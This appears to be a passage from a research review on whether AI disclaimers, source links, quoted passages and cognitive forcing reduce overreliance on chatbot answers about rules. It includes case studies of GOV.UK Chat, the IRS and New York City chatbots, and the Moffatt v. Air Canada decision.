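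More detailed warnings lower stated trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* by Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), 500 US adults looked at five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116, the only warning was the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk, giving an example conversation and explaining what was wrong with it. They had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate how important it was.

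People who saw the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't. Trust fell further when the cards described risks specific to health. Explaining how language models produce errors made no clear additional difference. The cards also reduced people's self-reported willingness to act on a chatbot's advice.

But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People could trust AI less in general and still be no better at telling which answers to doubt. The experiment also can't show what effect the usual disclaimer has, because Zhou and colleagues had no group without it, and no participant had to decide whether to follow a wrong answer.

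Among people who saw only the usual disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards reduced this difference in trust. Warnings probably help most by correcting the belief that a chatbot cannot be wrong, and this correction matters most for first-time users.

But lower trust doesn't necessarily change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that shows the claims in an AI answer about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with the tool than with an ordinary interface, but they relied on the model's output about as much. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from Spearing and colleagues, whose countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

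### Whether people act differently when the answer is wrong

Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for help with diagnoses. Students who saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes took its advice about as often as students who did not.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a larger effect. They recruited 400 people online, who each answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so it was often wrong.

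In one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might not have all the information about the person's situation. A second group saw advice with the model's least certain words highlighted. A third group saw an argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

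| Shown with the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Without any intervention, people were only 10 points more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice. The disclaimer widened that gap to 27 points. The other two interventions protected people better from wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, although those falls could be due to chance.

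The evidence for the disclaimer is modest. Its effect on how people responded to wrong advice was borderline significant, and the improvement in how well they told good advice from bad would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three interventions on two tasks with several measures, so one such result is not very surprising. The disclaimer did not significantly raise the number of correct final answers or improve the jar estimates comparably. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other tasks.

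Participants also could not follow the disclaimer's advice, because the researchers had asked them not to consult anything else. Any benefit must have come from thinking again, which can help someone answer a logic question but not find out an income limit.

In a classroom experiment with higher stakes, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*) gave 199 Canadian computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment that earned bonus marks. For about half of them, each reply ended with a reminder to check it. Students answered a difficult question on their own, then revised their answer with the tutor, which turned out to be bad at the topic. On average, they lost marks by using it and became more confident in their answers.

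Students with the disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained their questions more fully. The disclaimer may therefore have changed their behaviour, but they did not report trusting the tutor any less. In the PaperTrail study, by contrast, stated trust fell but behaviour stayed the same. Researchers who measure only trust could therefore misjudge whether a disclaimer works.

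The wording may explain part of the difference between these results. In both experiments by Bo and colleagues, every answer contained a notice with an instruction to check. The medical students saw only a general statement that mistakes happen. But the participants and tasks also differed, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of notice on the same questions.

Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to have a stronger effect than a general disclaimer about all answers. Kim and colleagues tested a search assistant that expressed uncertainty about some of its answers to medical questions, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such phrases reduce overreliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a test in which people could accept an AI's answer or look it up. They looked up about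 90% of the answers that included hedging words.

Phrases like these express uncertainty and are not disclaimers. They help only if the model has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, as it did in Spatharioti and colleagues' test of colour-coded measurements.

### Why general notices do so little

Specific warnings seem to work better than a general notice, which doesn't identify the sentence that is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more of an AI system's errors, in three kinds of task, when told where it tends to fail. For summaries of rules, a similar warning might tell readers that the summary covers the ordinary case and may leave out exceptions.

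The wording of the answer also works against the disclaimer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people accepted nearly 90% of the answers that the AI worded confidently, and about the same share of those it stated plainly, without expressing confidence or doubt. They seem to have taken plain statements as certain. A summary that says "you do not have to repay the money" therefore sounds certain, even with a standing warning about mistakes below it.

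Habituation is another likely cause. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research problems, notes that users can become desensitised to disclaimers over time. This can happen even to careful readers. If one in ten summaries is wrong, someone who checks ten has a 35% chance of finding no errors (0.9^10). If one in twenty is wrong, the chance rises to 60%. As models improve, checking turns up fewer errors, so readers learn to ignore the disclaimer even though the remaining errors are just as harmful.

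None of the experiments with disclaimers followed people for weeks, so there is little direct evidence of how quickly people stop reading them. A single session may overstate a disclaimer's effect because participants are seeing it for the first time. It may also understate the effect because many participants had seen similar lines in ChatGPT and may already have stopped reading them.

Even people who notice and believe the warning need time and skill to check the AI's answers. Some of the computer science students wanted citations or links to the course material to verify the tutor's answers. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's and not the student's.

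Finally, a disclaimer may lead some readers to trust the output more. One of Todkar's participants said the notice increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. The evidence is only a few comments in a study of 52 people, and the ratings show no clear effect either way.

### When a disclaimer puts people off correct answers

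A notice that makes people more careful can also make them reject correct advice. In one version of the test in *Relying on the Unreliable*, the AI hedged too much. People rejected many answers they should have accepted and scored 66% on average, compared with 98% in later rounds, when the hedging matched the AI's accuracy. A general disclaimer can't show people which answers to doubt, because it is the same for every answer.

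The cost depends on how well readers would do without the summary. As before, *e* is the error rate of summaries and *u* that of readers on their own. Let *a* be the fall in the share of readers who follow a wrong summary when a disclaimer appears, and *c* the fall in the share who follow a correct one. If everyone who abandons a summary works the rule out alone, the disclaimer prevents more mistakes than it causes when

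*e* × *a* × (1 − *u*) > (1 − *e*) × *c* × *u*.

The left side is the number of people who abandon a wrong summary and then get the rule right, and the right side is the number who abandon a correct one and then get it wrong. Because most summaries are correct, the right side can be larger even when *c* is smaller than *a*.

As an illustration, in the jellybean-estimation task of Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, the disclaimer reduced the share of people who moved more than halfway towards the advice from 80% to 74% when the advice was helpful, and from 61% to 53% when it was unhelpful. Both changes could be due to chance, and estimating jellybeans is not much like reading a regulation, but effects of this size are plausible.

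Suppose 1,000 people each read a summary, and 10% of the summaries are wrong. The disclaimer would lead eight people to abandon a wrong summary and 54 to abandon a correct one. If 30% of people misread the rule on their own, the disclaimer would prevent about six mistakes and cause about 16. If only 5% misread it, the disclaimer would prevent about eight and cause about three. The two effects balance when about 13% misread it.

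On the logic questions, by contrast, people with the disclaimer followed correct advice slightly more often. If that held for rules, the disclaimer would help whatever the value of *u*. So the case for a general disclaimer depends on what share of people abandon a correct summary because of it, which researchers have hardly measured for rules.

### Testing a disclaimer on a real rule

Of these experiments, only BIT's involved a legal rule, and Blanchard and colleagues note that few studies directly examine people using an organisation's own AI adviser. An experiment using correct and incomplete summaries of the rules on repaying the winter heating payment could also test whether disclaimers help.

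For each kind of summary, the researchers would randomly assign people to see no notice, the usual line that AI can make mistakes, or a notice that the summary may not list every kind of income that counts. They would wait until people had decided whether the pensioner should set money aside before asking whether they had seen a notice and how much they trusted the summary, because asking earlier would itself be a warning.

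The researchers would need about 270 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 44% in the share who follow a wrong summary. They would need about 770 per group to detect a fall from 80% to 74% in the use of a correct summary. With six groups of that size, the experiment would need about 4,600 people, slightly fewer than BIT recruited in 2023. A smaller study could detect that a disclaimer makes people less likely to follow wrong summaries but miss that it also makes them less likely to use correct ones.

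Some participants should also first use the assistant for several weeks on other questions, with the notice shown and most answers correct, so that the test includes people who have had time to get used to it.

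## Designs that lead people back to the source

A disclaimer asks readers to check a summary but doesn't make checking easier. Some designs do, for example by putting the relevant clause next to the summary. Others make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The recovery rate and the share of correct answers that people still accept both matter, as they do for disclaimers.

### Explanations and source links

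In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Recovery rate for wrong answers | Correct answers accepted |
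|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Source links | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and source links | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation helped people in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit when the answer was wrong.

Which design leads to more correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did here, links alone would lead to more correct answers than links with explanations only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, people would get 69% of answers right with links alone and 74% with explanations added. A publisher with a fairly accurate assistant could therefore reduce total mistakes by adding explanations, though people who received a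 wrong answer would catch it less often.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who did not, but the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. This supports the GOV.UK Chat designers' suspicion that links work partly as a sign of credibility.

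The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Oumi found that Google's overviews often link to pages that don't support the answer, and such links would probably help less.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People recovered from 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so people may have done better because those three questions were easier. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That might catch a summary with two different income limits, but a summary that omits an exception usually has no contradiction to detect.

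By contrast, explanations helped people catch more errors in the law-school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues used. The difference may lie in the effort of checking, since a logic question contains everything needed to test an argument, while a population figure can't be checked by reasoning alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise treats reliance as a trade-off between the effort and benefits of thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation of a benefit rule would make checking that easy if it named the condition that decides the case, because readers can compare that condition with their own circumstances.

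### Showing the passage

An assistant can show the relevant part of a long document instead of linking to the whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested this with 162 people, who judged whether 15 AI-generated statements about three news articles were correct. About 30% of the statements were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the statement's wording, and a third saw another model's account of whether the article supported the statement.

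The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated from each group's overall accuracy and the share of statements it accepted.

| Shown with the statement | Average time | Recovery rate for wrong statements | Correct statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| Model's verdict | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 98% |

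The paragraphs saved time without making people miss more errors, but they seem to have led people to reject more correct statements, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always settle the question. People were quickest with the verdict but missed more than half of the errors. They also accepted nearly every correct statement, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On these estimates, the group with the verdict would make the fewest mistakes if only 10% of statements were wrong. But accepting a wrong statement about a pension may do far more harm than rejecting a correct one and phoning to check.

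The verdict may have been unusually misleading because the researchers had asked the model to justify every statement, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why a statement was wrong instead. On the other hand, they excluded articles for which people hardly used the supporting material, so the recovery rates describe people who looked at it, which many would not do in ordinary use.

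Statements that combined information from several places were harder to judge, and people with the full article judged them most accurately. People with the verdict were significantly less accurate. People with the paragraphs were also less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. Many answers about rules combine information in this way, because an entitlement and its exceptions often appear in different sections.

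This design may also fail to catch omissions. The software found the paragraphs by searching for words in the AI's statement and its topic. If a summary leaves out an exception for people in hospital, the word "hospital" is probably missing from the search too, and the software may return only paragraphs that agree with the summary. To find omissions, it would also have to search for the conditions attached to the rule.

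Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also separated evidence from verdicts. The Google DeepMind team asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI checker helped by searching the web and copying out relevant quotations. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the checker was unsure. The checker judged only 60.5% of these correctly.

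Workers who saw the checker's search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly where the checker was right, compared with 71.3% for those who worked alone. Where it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so seeing the evidence did not lower their accuracy. When workers also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to as much as 86% where it was right but fell below that of unaided workers where it was wrong, despite warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading.

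The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool were more accurate without help than in the earlier round, quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. Most people who look up a benefit rule are more like the beginners, so quotations may still help them. An adviser who answers the same question every day may soon do better with the rule alone.

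### Linking each line of a summary to its clause

*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) describes a contract reader that splits a website's terms of service into summaries of at most 12 words. Clicking on a summary brings up the clause it came from. Colours show whether a clause favours the company or the user, and how relevant it is to that user. The design keeps the contract on the screen because only its original wording is legally binding. Some contracts state that even their headings play no part in interpretation.

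Twenty people each read the terms of two websites, one with TermSight and one in an ordinary reader with a table of contents. Each website's terms had 14 or 15 separate policies, and people had ten minutes. They found TermSight much easier, and 19 preferred it. Nineteen also clicked through from a summary to the contract at least once, and the average was 17 clicks. That is far more than people usually click on sources, but these participants had agreed to spend ten minutes reading a contract.

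They did not understand the contracts any better with TermSight. On six multiple-choice questions that required the original text, they averaged 2.00 correct answers with it and 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with it, but the difference was not significant. The amount of text may be part of the reason. For the social media site, TermSight marked 172 of 759 clauses as relevant to the reader, and only six of them contained the answers to the questions.

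Some participants compared the first few summaries with the contract, decided the software was good, and then relied mainly on the summaries. This is a sensible way to save time, but it catches frequent errors better than rare ones. Huang and colleagues found few errors in a sample of the software's output, but one of 113 example scenarios wrongly suggested that users might lose ownership of work they uploaded. A reader who stopped checking after ten good examples would probably miss a mistake like this.

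A similar tool for court judgments made reading faster. In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people without legal training read two Chinese theft judgments of about 14 pages, one as a PDF and one with an AI-generated overview whose points linked to passages in the judgment. Reading and answering five questions took 10.4 minutes with the tool and 14.7 minutes with the PDF. People rated their own understanding at 5.45 out of 7 with the tool and 3.95 with the PDF.

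Their scores on the questions averaged 8.81 out of 10 with the tool and 7.75 with the PDF, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle the matter, since it would have needed about 36 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. As with AI-simplified texts, readers' sense of how well they understood is a poor substitute for testing them.

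Some links led to several passages, and one participant complained about having to read them all. When participants later compared the tool with the PDF, they rated the PDF higher for verifiability, but 13 of the 16 ranked the tool first for checking sources efficiently.

The recovery rates for TermSight and JudgmentLens are unknown because the researchers did not plant errors in the summaries. The experiments show that people will use precise links and that the links make reading easier. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, highlighting saved law students time in much the same way, without giving them any AI-written text to check.

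### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time.

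Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs. They had to either make a choice first, which they could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers first analysed the three forcing designs together, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who saw its suggestion at once followed it, compared with 48% of those with a forcing design. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing, but 49% of people with no AI found it. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy, with 57% correct against 56%. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

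People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding thinking clearly benefited from forcing in choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. This is a serious drawback for a public service, because the people who most need help with a rule may be the least willing to work through an obstacle.

Newer tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Having them examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental effort, but people found a design built on "what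 if" questions more helpful. Designers who choose by user ratings might therefore reject the most effective design.

Forcing also takes time. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the direct answer each increased the time people spent on the advice, but the disclaimer did not increase it significantly.

Deciding first also does little for people looking up an unfamiliar rule, because they have no first answer to compare. It would make more sense to have them write down their circumstances, such as all their sources of income, before they see the summary. They could then compare the rule's conditions with their list, though researchers would have to test whether they do.

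### Putting the exceptions first

Reordering a summary gives the reader almost no extra work. The summary can begin by saying who the main rule does not apply to, so that even someone who reads only the first line sees the warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, a summary influenced people about twice as much when they read it before the reviews as when they read it after, which suggests that the opening has the most influence.

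That result concerns opinions about cameras and dog leashes, and it might not hold for exceptions. If a summary opened with the exceptions, most readers would have to get past a sentence that doesn't apply to them, and some might wrongly conclude that they don't qualify. Ten exceptions would also push the main point far down the screen. One compromise is to start with the exceptions that affect the most people or cause the largest losses, and state how many others there are.

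### Declining, asking and quoting

Declining to answer removes the risk that someone follows a wrong summary, but leaves the reader to work out the rule alone. By the earlier inequality, declining reduces mistakes only when *e* × *d* is greater than *u*. With the earlier invented figures, in which 80% of readers follow a wrong summary, the assistant should decline only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 37.5% for the hard rule or 6.25% for the easy one. A service that can refer people to a competent adviser should decline more often, because fewer of them would then get the rule wrong.

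This only works if the software can estimate its chance of error. The checker used by Jain and colleagues judged each sentence 50 times and took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. That confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. The researchers kept the checker's verdict when confidence was high and otherwise used the majority view of human workers. Across 1,918 sentences, accuracy rose from 87.7% with the checker alone to 89.3% with this combination, and to 91.3% when the workers also saw quotations. But repetition does not reveal every error, because if the only page the software finds is out of date, it may give the same wrong fee 50 times.

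An assistant can also tell users exactly what is missing. Blanchard and colleagues report that explicit statements that no source data exist have changed people's behaviour, but they think an organisation's assistant is unlikely to produce them on its own. Designers would have to build them in, for instance as a message that the guidance does not cover the user's situation.

When the answer depends on facts about the reader, a clarifying question is often better than a refusal. If GOV.UK Chat had asked LITRG's imagined pensioner about income other than the pension, it would not have needed to begin with a confident no. Questions also help people who don't know which facts matter. After the main JudgmentLens experiment, Chen and colleagues had participants try a general chatbot on another case, and one participant found it hard to think of questions without knowing which points mattered. However,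 clarifying questions take extra time, require readers to disclose personal details, and can cause errors if readers misunderstand them.

Offering two possible answers is a weaker substitute for asking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers to difficult questions scored 17.4 points higher than unaided people on those the model got right, with no significant change on those it got wrong. But when the question is about an entitlement, the two answers are usually "yes" and "no", which help a reader only if the assistant also states the condition that decides between them.

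When a paraphrase would change a condition's meaning, as when ChatGPT turned a contract's "Deliverables" into "work", the assistant can quote the rule instead. Software can copy the words directly from the official page, as Google DeepMind's checker did with its quotations, so the model cannot change them. Quoting may make the answer only slightly harder to understand, because simplifying legal texts raised comprehension by only 3.5 points in the Google experiment. But a quotation can mislead if it comes from an outdated rule or leaves out an exception.

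### One benefit rule in three versions

The following rule is invented:

(1) A person who cares for a relative for at least 20 hours a week may claim a travel grant of £30 a month.

(2) A person may not claim the grant for a month in which the relative spends more than 14 nights in hospital.

A man cares for his mother for 25 hours a week, and in March she spent 16 nights in hospital. He wants to know whether he can claim for March.

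| Version | What he reads | What he has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare summary | If you care for a relative for at least 20 hours a week, you can claim £30 a month for travel. | Nothing, so he will probably claim |
| Summary with a disclaimer | The same sentence, followed by "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Doubt a sentence that is true for most carers, find the rule and notice that paragraph 2 applies to him |
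| Exception quoted and linked | You can claim £30 a month for travel if you care for a relative for at least 20 hours a week, but not for "a month in which the relative spends more than 14 nights in hospital". (Link to paragraph 2) | Count the nights, and open the link if he is unsure what counts as a hospital |

The example shows what each version leaves the reader to do, but not how many carers would do it. Some would skip the second half of the last version, and others would follow the disclaimer and find paragraph 2.

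The last version also works only if the software finds the exception. If it had found only paragraph 1, it could have quoted and linked that paragraph, and the summary would have looked equally well sourced. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the model the whole rule instead of the best-matching paragraph, and by testing the assistant with one invented person for each exception. This is easy when the rule has two paragraphs, but if it had 20, a summary that quoted every exception would be nearly as long as the rule. The assistant could keep its answer shorter by asking the man whether his mother had spent any nights in hospital.

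## Assistants run by the body behind the rules, and who bears the loss

An authority that runs its own assistant controls both the official pages and the software. It can correct an outdated page, keep the assistant off the rest of the web and link each answer to its source. GOV.UK Chat, the main example, draws only on GOV.UK guidance, warns new users that AI can make mistakes and links every answer to its source pages. It can still mislead people, and they mostly bear the loss under the law.

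### Accuracy in the GOV.UK Chat pilots

According to the Government Digital Service's transparency record from October 2025, the assistant's software had divided about 100,000 GOV.UK pages into roughly 700,000 passages and retrieved the closest matches for each question. A model then checked the finished answer for tone, quality and anything that amounted to advice. Because a passage is only part of a page, the search could find a rule and miss an exception further down.

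In the first public pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version in the GOV.UK app 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

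This test is stricter than most because an incomplete answer fails outright, whereas a benchmark like CitizenQuery-UK deducts only part of the score for a missing fact. But the assessors could judge an answer only against the question the user typed. A pensioner who mentions a pension but forgets the rent from a spare room may get an answer that fits the question but is wrong for their circumstances. The people in the app pilot had also agreed to install unreleased software on an iPhone, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average person looking up a benefit.

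The assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. People who get no answer lose a little time, but they know they still have to look elsewhere.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The post lists 45 survey responses for the app, which matches these percentages (33 and 29 people), so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Only 7% of the people in the app pilot answered the survey, and those who liked the assistant may have been more likely to reply.

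The team also analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot, but none of its posts gives the share of answers for which users opened a source link. That share matters because the links are the main safeguard. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a fictitious AI, people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. If GOV.UK Chat's users behave similarly, most of them read only the answer.

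The pilots also do not establish *u*, the share of people who would get the rule wrong without the assistant. According to the transparency record, people found the assistant faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to the site's search box. In the web pilot, 99 people each completed five timed tasks. The same method could show how many people reach the right answer with the assistant and with the search box, but the post on the pilots doesn't give that comparison.

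### What a tax charity found

LITRG asked the assistant common tax questions in May 2026, the month it officially launched. One was whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. The assistant correctly gave the threshold of £10,000 in savings income, added that other factors might still require a return, and explained how people pay tax without filing one. LITRG found the answer comprehensive and useful.

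The assistant did worse on a question about giving a house to a sister, replying that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver can owe tax on the rise in the house's value despite receiving no money. If the house has always been the giver's only home, a relief normally removes the tax, and the answer would be right. But someone giving away a second home could owe tens of thousands of pounds.

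The reply about the winter heating payment was wrong in a less obvious way. It began with a confident no and mentioned total income only further down. An assessor could reasonably pass it, because every fact the reader needed was in the answer or behind its link. The same content could have been much safer in a different order, for example if the reply had opened with "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000".

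*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's page for users, says the links make it "simple to double-check" an answer. That is true of the savings threshold, which is a single figure. To check the answer about the house, readers have to find out that a gift can count as a disposal, and nothing in the question prompts them to look for this.

LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, though it stresses that its sample was much smaller. It doesn't give a percentage, and its test can't show how common such errors are. Tax may also be harder than the average topic, and the Government Digital Service has published only an overall figure.

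### The US tax agency's scripted chatbot

The IRS was more cautious. Its chatbot for people with unpaid tax or missing returns uses no generative AI and gives answers that staff have prepared in advance, so it can't make up a rule. But TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) describes how often it failed to help.

In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some led to a broken link, and one offered a downloadable form without instructions for filling it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. When they entered "Debit Card", it repeated its opening menu, and some terms produced lines of computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

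The auditors did not report any misstated tax rules, so these figures don't estimate *e*, the share of answers that are wrong on the point that matters. They show the drawbacks of having staff write every answer. The tax chatbot often had no useful answer to give, and Emma, the immigration assistant that Blank and Osofsky studied, gave scripted answers that left out exceptions.

The IRS also had not assessed the chatbot's accuracy and had no performance measures for it. Even so, officials credited automated chatbots with a fall in demand for the helpline. After each session, the chatbot asked two questions and told the taxpayer that the agency was collecting the feedback to improve its service, but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies. The IRS has since agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations and reports that it has corrected the links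 and responses.

The report also lists 54% of live chats with staff as unresolved. That figure includes people who left before anybody replied, and the data are poor. The agency's system recorded one employee as handling 603 chats at once, when the limit was three.

People who give up on the chatbot can visit a walk-in centre, but they may not get a good answer there either. Bramwell (2026) reports in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* that the inspector general's staff made 91 unannounced visits to 82 centres during the 2025 filing season and did not receive full assistance on 30 of the visits.

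### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, built on Microsoft's AI service. City officials promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, journalists from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that businesses would have broken the law by following some of its answers. It said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

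The city responded with a stronger notice, telling users to double-check every answer and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. THE CITY (2024) reported that the wrong answers continued. When a journalist asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The notice was on the page, but the model's answers evidently did not reflect it.

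The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) reviewed the chatbot. The city's technology office told auditors that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by the number of questions gives an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office also left out answers that it had itself marked as having "room for improvement".

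The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office calculated the negative ratings as a share of all answers, about 2%, while the auditors calculated them as a share of rated answers, 71%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because users can't flag errors they don't notice.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The chatbot gave no useful reply to a question about summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

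The city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By then, visitors had to accept its limitations before using it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had just taken office, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had noticed the journalists' reports, which prompted the decision.

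Nobody has counted the businesses that followed the wrong answers. Any that did would still have been responsible for their actions. For example, an employer who kept workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would still have owed them the money.

### A chatbot's mistake about an airline fare

In a panel discussion in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department worked on the New York chatbot, mentioned an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about lost trust, but a government is also much less likely than an airline to have to pay for such a mistake.

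*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel.

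Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund within days. Air Canada refused, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

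Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part to trust. Moffatt received C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

The reasoning about the link could affect any organisation that relies on source links as a safeguard, but the decision is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "rather superficially". Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not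 have used AI.

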